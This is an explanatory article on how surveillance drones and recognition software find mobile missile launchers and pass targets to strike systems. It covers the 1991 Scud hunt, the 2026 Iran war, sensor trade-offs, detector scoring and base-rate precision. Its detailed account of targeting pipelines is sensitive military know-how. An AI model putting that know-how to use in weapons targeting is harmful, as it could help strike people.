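# Drones that detect mobile missile launchers and pass the targets to strike-management systems

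## Why mobile launchers are hard to find, and what the chain from sensor to weapon does

A mobile missile launcher, or transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a heavy truck that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. States put missiles on trucks because an enemy can map a fixed launch pad in peacetime and bomb it at the start of a war, whereas crews can hide a truck before and after firing. Several nuclear powers rely on mobile launchers for part of their deterrent.

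Pilots, commandos and photo analysts used to hunt for mobile launchers. Surveillance drones, which military writers call ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) drones, now do much of the watching, and some also carry weapons. Software searches their camera and radar images for objects that look like launchers. The locations can then go to a strike-management system, which is software that receives targets, checks and ranks them, proposes weapons and sends each proposal to whoever must approve it. According to press and official accounts, Israel and the United States have used both kinds of software in the war against Iran that they began on 28 February 2026.

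The sensor-to-shooter chain consists of all the steps between a sensor's first observation and the release of a weapon. Its speed matters because a launcher spends little time in the open.

### The firing cycle

Launchers are the scarce part of a missile force. Most Iranian missile types can launch only from their own specialised vehicle, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews*, a report from the first week of the 2026 war. A launcher that survives can fire again, so destroying one leaves the missiles it would have fired later without a launcher.

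A crew of perhaps five to ten loads the missile under cover, in a tunnel or a barn or beneath a bridge. They also enter the data it needs to reach its target, including weather, navigation, and the shape and rotation of the Earth. This preparation can take as little as an hour. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the Oslo Nuclear Project, told the newspaper that a soldier may have to transfer the data through a wire, which nobody wants to do outdoors with drones overhead. The truck, which can be 20 metres long, then drives to a firing site. A crew that has prepared the site and trained on it can set up, raise the missile and fire in as little as ten minutes. Firing from a roadside or a field can add another thirty minutes, because the crew has to steady the truck on hydraulic arms and redo calculations. The missile launches 15 to 20 seconds after someone presses the button. Satellites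 detect its heat, and the crew packs up and heads for shelter.

These figures vary considerably with the type of fuel. A solid-fuelled missile can launch within minutes of being raised upright, according to Ynet's *Game-changer partnership*, an Israeli account of the same campaign. A liquid-fuelled one needs several dozen minutes of fuelling, which the crew does in the open. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-minute turnaround, unless the figure refers to solid-fuelled missiles or to crews that found a way to fuel under cover. Together, the reports suggest that a launcher stands exposed for about ten minutes in the best case, forty at an improvised site, and possibly more than an hour when open-air fuelling is added. All of these are estimates by outside specialists and Israeli journalists, and nobody has published an Iranian crew's log to check them against.

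Driving adds more time, but a launcher on the road isn't exposed in the same way. Ynet reports that Iran mounted many of its missiles on trucks that look like ordinary container lorries when closed. By day they travel the highways among real ones, and the attackers can't bomb every lorry. So the hunters can use only the time when a sensor can see the vehicle and a person or software can tell it from a real lorry. For a disguised launcher, that time may begin only when the container opens.

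### One launcher, six steps

The US military divides the pursuit of such a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe this sequence in their joint targeting manual as dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets that turn up too late for the ordinary planning cycle. Soldiers call it the kill chain, according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reprint of doctrine from The Lightning Press.

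Suppose a launcher leaves a tunnel in the Zagros Mountains, where Iran has many of its missile caves, and heads for a levelled pad nearby. It will stand there for ten minutes.

A camera cannot detect a possible launcher while the truck is underground, so the earliest chance comes when it drives out, and only if a sensor already covers that exit. In 2026, Israeli attack drones watched such exits. According to Ynet, the drones don't have to circle directly overhead, because satellites and ground sensors can help identify a launch, but they must be close enough to hit the missile before it is fired.

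Fixing the launcher means establishing exactly where it is and what it is. The target location error, the distance between the reported and true positions, has to be small enough for the weapon that will follow. Identity matters just as much, and a truck's length and number of axles aren't enough to establish that it is a launcher. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) says that in dynamic targeting, forces obtain positive identification during the fix step.

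Tracking links successive detections into one record, so staff know that the vehicle seen under the bridge at noon is the same one seen on the pad ten minutes later. Unlike the other steps, tracking can save time, because if a drone follows the truck from the tunnel, staff can do the slow checking while the truck is still driving.

In the target step, staff choose a weapon, check what else is near the launcher, review the rules in force and get approval. The engage step covers the order to fire and the weapon's flight, which is short for a drone close by and much longer for a jet on the other side of the country. The laser that guides a bomb can be on a different aircraft or on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*, from 2000, describes drones and ground troops marking targets for others. The last step is battle damage assessment, which means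 judging what the weapon hit and whether the target still works.

For a launcher that nobody was already watching, the find step takes the whole ten minutes. The first sure sign is the heat of the launch, and by then the missile has gone. The launcher is still worth destroying, but it is moving again. If it drives at speed *v* and the hunters arrive after a time *t*, it is somewhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)², so the area to search grows with the square of the delay. At 50 kilometres an hour, ten minutes give about 220 square kilometres, twenty minutes about 870, and fifty minutes nearly 5,500. Roads and limited hiding places reduce these areas, but doubling the delay still makes the search much more than twice as hard.

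The timing is quite different when a drone's camera is already on the launcher, because find, fix and track can be complete before the missile starts to rise. The remaining steps are approval, the hand-over to a weapon and the weapon's flight. The Irish Times reports that drones over Iran allowed commanders to order strikes almost at once, though it gives no times for the separate steps.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

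Most writing on the subject uses the 1991 Gulf War as its benchmark. The United States and its allies had command of the air over Iraq but could not show that they had bombed a single mobile launcher. Iraq had modified the Soviet Scud missile to reach Israel. It began firing at Israel on 18 January, and soon at Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, had described the weapon as "militarily insignificant", and his air force turned to the mobile launchers only four days into the campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. The attacks were politically dangerous because the Arab members might leave the coalition if Israel struck back.

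The coalition first struck Iraq's fixed launch sites, where it hit decoys. Iraq fired only from trucks, and RAND's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* has a long chapter on how it kept them from being destroyed. Soviet crews had needed as much as 90 minutes to set up and fire. After years of practice against Iran, Iraqi crews had cut this to under half an hour, and coalition planners didn't know it. The crews hid in gullies, culverts and highway underpasses. They disguised some of the supply vehicles as civilian buses and put out convincing decoys, some from East Germany. When the war began, American intelligence estimated that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers, but the Pentagon later thought this estimate too low.

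Bad weather and good hiding made it very difficult to catch launchers before they fired, so air commanders kept strike aircraft circling over suspected launch areas and hoped to hit the launchers as they fled. The pilots had infrared sensors and ground-imaging radar, but a launcher looked almost exactly like a lorry on both.

Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. (A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, whether or not it attacks anything.) The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the Pentagon's post-war study, counts roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's missiles. According to a passage from the survey reprinted in PBS Frontline's *Weapons*, crews of circling strike aircraft saw a Scud go up 42 times, but in only eight of those cases did they find a target well enough to release a weapon. They had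 seen a flame, often from far away at night, and usually could not find the truck beneath it. RAND's retelling has the crews sighting the launchers themselves 42 times, which makes the search sound easier than it was.

Aircrews nevertheless reported destroying about eighty mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another twenty or so. The survey could not confirm any of the aircrews' kills. Most of the objects they hit, and perhaps all, were decoys, tanker trucks or other things with a similar signature. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats this finding. Commanders were more cautious and announced 16 mobile launchers destroyed. Iraq said the coalition had hit none, and Time reported that a spokesman for the United Nations inspectors had no evidence against this. The inspectors found launchers that had survived, 19 by one count that RAND cites, though that number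 may include parts of vehicles. Subtracting 19 from 36 would not give a reliable number of kills, because both figures are weak.

A better argument is that the hunt at least slowed the firing, and there is some evidence for it. An American military history released by the US Department of Defense (1996) credits the hunt with cutting the rate from five missiles a day in the first ten days to one a day afterwards. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a partly declassified assessment, adds that after the second week there were only four launches a week from western Iraq, where the search was most intense, and that the region's share of all launches kept shrinking. The agency did not consider its figures on Iraq's slower tempo conclusive.

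RAND's objections are good. Launches rose again in the last week of the war, which suggests that the crews had adapted. After the first week, Iraq also fired about as often at Israel from the west, where commandos were searching, as at the Arab states from the south, where they were not. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's account of a shrinking western share. Because aircraft patrolled both regions, the similar rates are mainly evidence against the commandos' contribution. The patrols probably made crews move more and fire less often, while destroying few launchers or none. RAND adds that the hunt still served its political purpose by helping to persuade Israel to stay out of the war.

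The commandos faced a different delay, which came after they had found and fixed a launcher. British Special Air Service teams drove through the western desert at night and looked for launchers with little more than their own eyes. When they found one, their message went to the air control centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, and then to the pilots. Even after liaison officers had improved the procedure, 50 minutes or more passed between identification and bombing, while an Iraqi crew needed less than 30 to set up and fire. Some teams gave up on radioing for aircraft and attacked vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

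The Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the key to future success was intelligence good enough to narrow the search area before aircraft arrived. Faster messages alone would not have been enough, in its view. Its analysts had drawn arcs of 580 to 620 kilometres around the likely targets to mark where launches could come from. By the end of the first week they could see that Iraq was firing from a small number of "launch baskets", but these still covered too much ground for aircraft to search.

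The 2003 invasion of Iraq did little to test that advice, because Iraq fired shorter-range missiles and no Scuds, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. CBS News' *U.S.: No Scuds Or WMD Found In Iraq* reported that special forces searching the western desert had so far found neither missiles nor launchers. In Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026), Hoffmann describes the results of both wars as limited and says Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 was arguably the first to hit launchers at scale.

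### What "without human intermediaries" can mean

In the 1991 Gulf War, people carried out every step from sensor to weapon. A soldier recognised the launcher, staff in Riyadh and controllers in the radar aircraft passed the message on, and a pilot dropped the bomb. When a newer system is said to work "without human intermediaries", this could mean that no person recognises the launcher, that no person relays the message, or that no person releases the weapon. The evidence for these three claims is very uneven.

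Nobody watches all of the raw drone video, and this is well documented. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software sort through drone footage, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Ynet's *The first AI war* describes a system that scans thousands of hours of such footage and flags vehicles, people and weapons for intelligence operators. The evidence for launchers in particular is a little weaker. Egozi, in *AI-Powered Hermes 900 Hunts Iranian Missile Launchers In 24/7 U.S.-Israeli Operation*, cites unnamed defence sources who say that software used with this large Israeli drone combines images from several sensors and flags likely launchers. People still check what the software flags, and The Journal points out that they have most to add when lorries are disguised. But if software views the footage first, people may never look at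 a launcher that it fails to flag.

A separate claim is that the launcher's location passes from one system to the next without a person retyping it or reading it out over a radio. This machine-to-machine transfer would remove much of the delay that the British teams ran into. The evidence for it is mostly official description. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, a senior Israeli military official says that artificial intelligence now forms part of command systems from the General Staff down. According to the article, a system called Tashan identifies launchers immediately after they fire so that forces can quickly destroy them. This makes a fast hand-over credible but doesn't establish how many people handle the data on the way.

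There is even less evidence from individual strikes. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined American strike videos, some of which imply that drones were cueing rocket launchers on the ground, and judged it unclear whether they were. The people who run the systems have documented direct transfer in general terms, but it is only claimed for any particular launcher in Iran. Even a confirmed transfer would not show who decides to strike, because coordinates can cross a network in a second and then wait for an officer's decision.

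The third claim, that nobody approves the strike, has the gravest consequences, but for launcher hunting the public evidence does not support it. Human approval means that a person with the power to refuse decides that a weapon may strike a given target. Published descriptions of the American system, Maven, include this step. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a 2024 US government release, according to which Maven's current version helps with chain-of-command approval for strikes. How well approval works as a check when targets arrive quickly is a separate question. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the degree of automation varies by task, and that several Western militaries ask for "appropriate" human involvement, which is less than strict control over every action.

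Weapons that choose their own targets exist elsewhere. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that did so in a demonstration, using a map that a human had drawn. In Ukraine, an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it can search for and identify its target alone even if the link fails. The operator then approves an area and a kind of target, but not the particular vehicle that the drone hits. The same expert says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, and neither report is about hunting missile launchers.

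## How a drone's sensors and software pick out a launcher

No single sensor records everything that recognition software could use to tell a launcher from a lorry, so a large surveillance drone carries several. The Hermes 900, the Israeli drone that Egozi describes over Iran, can carry up to 450 kilograms of equipment and stay up for 35 to 36 hours, at altitudes approaching 30,000 feet. Available equipment includes cameras for visible light and heat, two kinds of radar, a wide-area camera system called SkEye, and hyperspectral sensors, which split light into many narrow bands and can help to tell paint from leaves. Operators choose a different mix for each mission, so this list doesn't show what any particular drone carried.

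### What each sensor records and misses

The electro-optical and infrared (EO/IR) turret is a swivelling mount with two zoom cameras, one for visible light and one for heat. The visible-light picture is the easiest for a person to check, but it needs daylight. The infrared camera also works at night, because it records the heat of the engine, exhaust and tyres. It may miss a truck that has stood for hours with its engine off, because the truck can be almost as cool as the ground around it. Thick cloud blocks both cameras.

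Software also identifies vehicles less accurately from farther away. Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023), in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, used a US Army collection of infrared video that shows ten kinds of vehicle from one to five kilometres away. Their software named the vehicle correctly in more than 99% of images out to four kilometres and in 93.6% at five. The drop at five kilometres is more informative than the scores themselves, which are probably too high. Each video has 1,800 frames, and the researchers divided the collection at random into training and test sets, so many test images may be near-copies of training images.

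Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and combines the echoes collected along the flight path into one image. The image is as sharp as one from an antenna far longer than the aircraft could carry. SAR works at night and through cloud. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) gives it the longest range of the sensors compared, but counts its cost, size and power consumption as drawbacks. The radar's transmissions can also reveal where the drone is.

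A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image looks little like a photograph because metal corners and flat plates appear bright and a grainy pattern called speckle covers everything. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. Images of the same truck therefore vary more, which makes different trucks harder to tell apart. A vehicle that moves while the radar is collecting echoes comes out blurred, so SAR is better suited to parked launchers.

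Ground moving target indication (GMTI) uses radar to detect moving vehicles, including a launcher on the road. The radar measures the small change in the frequency of an echo from an approaching or receding object and displays the object as a dot on a map. It can search a large area quickly in any weather. But the dot doesn't show the vehicle's shape, so a launcher on a busy highway looks the same as the hundreds of other vehicles around it. The dot disappears when the truck stops, and a truck driving straight across the radar's line of sight barely registers. Egozi lists SAR and GMTI together as one payload, which would let an operator follow a dot until it stops and then take a radar image of that spot.

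Wide-area cameras cover a whole district at once, but in less detail than a turret zoomed in on one truck. According to Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, the SkEye camera watches up to 80 square kilometres from a Hermes 900 drone, and its software detects events such as launch preparations as they begin. Analysts can also play the recording backwards to find out where a vehicle came from. The article relies heavily on Shuki Yehuda, the chief technology officer of Elbit Systems, which makes both the drone and the camera, and it cites no independent test.

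### Area against detail

The trade-off between coverage and detail depends on the ground sample distance, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Suppose a high-definition camera with a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels looks straight down at a fairly small launcher, 12 metres long and 3 metres wide. If each pixel covers a width of *g* metres, the launcher fills 36/*g*² pixels and the frame covers about 2.07 million × *g*² square metres. Doubling *g* therefore quadruples the area in view but leaves a quarter as many pixels on the launcher.

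| Ground per pixel | Launcher in pixels | Ground in one frame | Frames to cover 80 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 120 × 30 | 0.02 km² | about 3,860 |
| 0.3 m | 40 × 10 | 0.19 km² | about 430 |
| 0.5 m | 24 × 6 | 0.52 km² | about 155 |
| 1 m | 12 × 3 | 2.07 km² | about 39 |

Researchers usually call an object small if it fills fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). This launcher counts as small once each pixel covers more than 19 centimetres, and at 19 centimetres per pixel the frame is only 360 metres wide. A person might still recognise a long truck at 40 by 10 pixels, but not at 12 by 3.

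A wide-area camera gets around the limit by having far more pixels. Covering SkEye's 80 square kilometres at half a metre per pixel takes 320 million pixels. Ynet doesn't give the camera's resolution, so readers can't tell from the article whether SkEye could show a launcher's features or only a lorry-sized object.

### From image to labelled box

Software called a detector searches these images, drawing a box around each object it finds and labeling it. Most detectors work on images of a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a high-definition frame to that width would reduce a 40-pixel launcher to about 13 pixels. The software therefore cuts large images into tiles that overlap, so that a truck split by the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

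In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched for air-defence missile sites in satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, divided into some 66,000 tiles. They trained one of their networks on launchers (TELs), and it is one of the few published detectors for such vehicles.

Each tile then passes through a neural network, a long series of adjustable filters. The early filters respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to combinations of these, perhaps a row of wheels or a long cylinder behind a cab. As Chern, Groener and colleagues (2020) explain in *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)*, the network learns these features from images in which people have boxed and labelled the objects, so programmers don't have to specify them.

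Older detectors search a picture piece by piece. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) describes a method that slides a window across the picture and uses a network to classify what is in it at every stop, which is simple but slow. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which dates from 2016, predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass. Detectors in the newer DETR family use the same kind of network as language models and compare each part of the picture with the rest, so an object's surroundings can influence its label.

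The software gives every label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If someone has compared the scores with the truth on similar images and adjusted them to match, a launcher label with a score of 0.9 should be right nine times out of ten. Without that adjustment, it may be right more or less often.

The detector often draws several slightly offset boxes around one truck. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. It can also delete a correct box when two launchers stand side by side. Some recent detectors, including DETR, avoid the step because they are trained to produce one box per object.

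The software also discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold that people set. Chern and colleagues advise lowering it when missing an object would be worse than a false detection, and raising it when the reverse is true. Cannaday and colleagues used 0.9 for whole missile sites and 0.99 for the objects inside them. In a launcher hunt, a low threshold gives analysts more false detections to check, while a high one may cause the software to discard a real launcher before they see it.

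### How researchers score the boxes

To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes people have drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Researchers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Detections of small objects fail this rule more easily. Suppose the launcher fills 40 by 10 pixels and the detector draws a box of the right size, but shifted 5 pixels across the launcher's width. The boxes share 200 pixels and together cover 600, so the IoU is 0.33 and the detection counts as a miss, although the box is only a metre and a half off. If the launcher fills 120 by 30 pixels, the same 5-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.71 and the detection counts as correct. Chern and colleagues lowered the requirement to 0.2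 when searching for gas wells, and their scores improved.

The standard summary of a detector's performance is average precision. Researchers vary the threshold and average the precision (the share of flagged objects that are correct) across levels of recall (the share of real objects that the detector flags). Averaging the results for all object classes gives the mean average precision. A stricter version repeats the calculation for ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

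Detectors not trained on military images still score poorly by these measures on small vehicles seen from the air. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The footage wasn't public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. They only had to mark people and vehicles, not identify the type of vehicle. The best average precision on aerial images was about 27%, at the lenient IoU of 0.5. No detector reached 10% on the stricter measure for small objects in aerial images.

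Some of the errors would matter little in practice. In some images the software found the tank but its box left out the gun barrel, which the human-drawn box included, and this lowered the IoU. All the aerial footage came from one French site. The study is better evidence of what civilian training data can do than of how systems in service perform, since their makers presumably have military images to train on.

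In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores, between 60% and 70% at an IoU of 0.5. Their 1,700 drone images include the classes "missile" and "multiple rocket launcher". But they trained and tested on parts of the same collection, which is a much easier test than unfamiliar footage.

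Their comparison of thermal, night-vision and grey images doesn't show how real sensors compare, because they made all three from ordinary photographs. The "thermal" version is a grey picture in false colours and contains no information about heat. It scored 68%, against 60% for the plain grey version, and that gap can only come from contrast, colouring and chance in training.

### From boxes to a track

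Software links detections into a track by predicting where each box will be in the next frame and looking for a new box that overlaps the prediction. The track also helps remove false detections, because a shadow that resembles a launcher in one frame often stops resembling one as the drone moves.

Tracking a vehicle by matching overlapping boxes between frames depends heavily on the camera's frame rate. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. At 25 frames a second it moves just over half a metre between frames, so successive boxes overlap almost completely. At one frame a second it moves more than its own length, and the boxes may not overlap at all. The tracker must then rely on the truck's appearance or estimated speed, and in a line of similar trucks it can easily follow the wrong one. Slow frame rates are common enough in the field to have their own research,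 including *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025), which Ukraine's national research foundation helped fund.

### Telling the drone where to look

Searching everywhere is impractical, even with good software. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to classify millions of small patches of ground. The same detector would make about nine errors over a single square kilometre around a tunnel mouth. This is the reason for cueing, which means using another source of information to choose where the drone looks.

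The cue for where to search may be old intelligence, such as a list of tunnels, bridges and levelled pads. Cannaday and colleagues used a similar approach in their software, which first searched for whole missile sites and then looked for launchers, missiles and pads at each candidate location. The second step removed more than 85% of the false sites and kept all 16 real ones. A ballistic missile launcher alone on a road has no such surroundings for the software to check.

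The cue can also come from another sensor, such as a moving-target radar that detects a vehicle leaving a known hiding place. The EO/IR camera then turns and zooms in. Yehuda told Ynet that a software "agent" can scan a large area continuously and then zoom in on suspicious activity or send a drone to investigate. He said the operator learns of an enemy truck within a minute and decides whether to strike it. This is a manufacturer's description of what its products can do, and he gives no figures for launchers in Iran.

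Tashan, an Israeli system, locates missile launchers from their launches. The Israeli air force uses it in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen, according to Ynet. It could rely on satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radar that traces the missile's path back to its starting point, or both. The published account doesn't cover which sensors it uses or whether any part of it runs on a drone.

A drone cued by a launch has only minutes to get the launcher in view. If the 80 square kilometres that SkEye covers form a circle centred on the launch point, the edge is five kilometres away, and a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour reaches it in six minutes. A drone that arrives later than that has to search. If a drone was already recording the area, analysts can find the launch in the recording and follow the launcher forwards to its current position or backwards to where it came from.

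### On the aircraft or on the ground

Where the software runs depends largely on how much data the drone's radio link can carry and how much electrical power the aircraft can spare for computers.

A wide-area camera can produce far more data than a drone can normally transmit. If it takes two black-and-white pictures a second, each of 320 million pixels at one byte per pixel, it produces about 5 gigabits a second before compression. Compression shrinks the stream but tends to discard the fine detail needed to spot a small launcher. Detection software on the drone avoids most of this problem because it can send just a colour cut-out of 64 by 64 pixels, about 12 kilobytes, with the position, time and detection score. But unless the drone stores the full pictures, people on the ground can't go back to look for a launcher that the software missed.

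Running the detector on board takes power. Shuvo and colleagues' small detector needed roughly 10 milliseconds for each 640-by-640 image. They trained it on an Nvidia T4, a graphics processor that draws about 70 watts. If they also measured the timing on a T4, that processor would need nearly eight seconds to search one wide-area picture cut into about 780 tiles. Keeping up with two pictures a second would take about 16 processors and more than a kilowatt. Newer chips are more efficient, and software can skip tiles of empty desert, so these figures are only a rough guide to the power needed.

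The power available on a drone also affects accuracy. Larger detectors need more computing for every image, but Liezenga and colleagues found that they generally outperformed smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues list memory, computing and power as limits on radar recognition aboard drones and satellites.

The survey also describes an older design that suggests a compromise. In 1993, Lincoln Laboratory, a US military research centre, divided radar recognition into three stages. The first quickly discards ground that obviously holds no target. The second looks more closely and removes natural objects that resemble a target. The third, which is slow, identifies the vehicle from what remains. A drone could run the first stage itself and send the remaining patches to larger computers on the ground, where staff can also compare them with intercepted signals and images from other aircraft.

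How the Hermes 900 divides the work between the aircraft and the ground isn't public. Egozi writes of "onboard artificial intelligence" but also reports that developers are working to move more of it onto the aircraft, which suggests that much of it still runs on the ground. The Ynet articles don't say how much recognition happens on board either.

### The shortage of launcher images

Training a detector requires many labelled images of its target, but overhead pictures of missile launchers are scarce because states hide the launchers. Military archives surely hold more pictures than are available to researchers. Public image collections mostly show other vehicles.

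The best-known radar collection, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s. It has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, among them tanks, troop carriers, a bulldozer and an army truck, but no missile launcher. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that the ground in the training and test images is so alike that software can score well even when the vehicle is missing from the picture. Researchers still use MSTAR. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), for example, uses it to test a model that works with both pictures and text. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese collection from 2026, has 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types.

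Cannaday and colleagues gathered 2,733 examples of launchers, all from known air-defence sites in China, where the vehicles stand on or near prepared pads. A detector trained on these examples might well miss an Iranian launcher built to look like a container lorry.

Labelling also takes time. Chern and colleagues spent 404 hours marking 12,214 gas wells, about two minutes each. Launchers could take longer because, unlike gas wells, they may be disguised.

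When developers have few examples, they usually use transfer learning, which means taking a network that has learned general visual features from a huge set of everyday photographs and training it further on the few examples they have. Cannaday and colleagues started this way. In Liezenga and colleagues' test, extra training on civilian drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one detector's average precision on aerial military footage from 17.5% to 27.1%, but made the detector worse on footage shot from the ground. Zhou and colleagues warn that features learned from photographs may not fit radar images, which form differently.

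Labels for one sensor's images can also help train a classifier for another's. Sami and colleagues had labels only for infrared images of their ten vehicles and used a second network to turn these images into imitation daylight pictures. The resulting classifier correctly identified 71.6% of real daylight images without any daylight labels. Labelling a tenth of the daylight images raised this to 94.9%.

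Developers can also fill the gap with synthetic images, either by placing a three-dimensional model of a vehicle in artificial landscapes or by having an image generator produce new pictures of it. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues tested the image-generator method on 15 types of military vehicle, none of them a missile launcher. They adapted a commercial image generator to each type using 8 or 24 real photographs, then had it make 150 new pictures per type. With 8 photographs, the new pictures raised the detector's mean average precision by up to 8 points. Controlling the vehicle's outline and the camera angle as well added another 4 points with 8 photographs, but gave no further gain with 24.

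An image generator can put a vehicle in snow or dust, but it has no information about the back of the vehicle if no photograph shows it. Artificial pictures also differ from real ones more broadly, a problem that *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) calls the simulation-reality gap. The standard remedies are to mix real images into the training data or to finish training on real ones. *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) found that artificial satellite pictures helped most when combined with some real ones. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) lists several successes with artificial training images but warns that the practice carries risks.

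Camouflage makes the shortage worse, because developers need examples of each vehicle under each kind of cover. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports finding web photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of its 15 vehicle types. The photographs were taken at ground level from close by, and the vehicles were usually still easy to find, but similar types were hard to tell apart. Finding the vehicles would presumably also be hard from a drone several kilometres away.

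Combat footage is the most realistic source of training video. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting software on 500,000 hours of video from the war in Ukraine. One person would need 57 years of continuous viewing to watch it all, so software will have to do much of the sorting before anyone labels a vehicle. The footage should contain the smoke, blur and damage that staged collections lack, but it probably contains few vehicles like Iran's launchers.

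## How often the detections are right

A detector can miss a launcher or flag something that isn't one. Besides recall and precision, researchers measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-launchers that the software flags.

In the usual notation, TP (true positives) is the number of launchers flagged and FN (false negatives) the number missed. FP (false positives) is the number of other objects flagged, and TN (true negatives) the number correctly ignored:

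- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of launchers that the system detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, so neither changes when launchers become rarer. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are launchers, and it falls as launchers become rarer. An officer looking at a flagged truck needs to know the precision, because it is the chance that the truck is a launcher.

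### Five launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose that drones film 10,000 vehicles in a day, that five of them are launchers, and that the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five launchers and about 50 of the other 9,995 vehicles. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 4.5 / 54.5, or about 8%.

The same detector is 99.5% accurate, measured as the share of all vehicles it sorts correctly. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate but would find no launchers. For rare objects, a high accuracy figure is almost useless for judging how far to trust an alert.

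To reach 90% precision, the detector could raise only 0.5 false alarms for its 4.5 correct detections. That requires a false-alarm rate of 0.5 / 9,995, or about 0.005%, which is one hundredth of the earlier rate. Better recall would hardly help, since finding all five launchers would bring precision only to 9% if the detector still raised 50 false alarms.

The calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds:

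odds after an alert = odds before it × (recall / false-alarm rate)

Here the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are about 1 to 2,000 before an alert. An alert multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.005, or 180, which raises them to about 1 to 11. If the same drone and software watch a tunnel mouth where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the odds are 1 to 19 before an alert and 180 to 19 after it, so precision is about 90%. Cueing also makes each alert more likely to be correct.

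The launcher detector that Cannaday and colleagues trained on satellite images had a recall of 99.7% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, slightly above the 0.5% assumed here. They measured these rates on a collection with about equal numbers of images with and without launchers. In the example's traffic, a detector with those rates would flag all five launchers and 62 other vehicles, for a precision of about 7%.

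Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because most of the images without launchers showed ground near missile sites. When the researchers repeated the test with harder examples (missiles and empty launch pads), recall fell to 97.5% and the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.6%. They did not add lorries, which make up most of what appears in drone footage of a highway.

### A search of south-eastern China

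A University of Missouri search shows how the rarity of targets affects detection in real images. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained a network on 94 air-defence missile sites in China, all outside the search area. They shifted, flipped and rotated pictures of the sites to make nearly 900,000 training images. For each site they also used four images of ground five kilometres away. On test images from the same collection, the network recognised 96.7% of the sites and correctly rejected 99.7% of the other images, an average accuracy of 98.2%.

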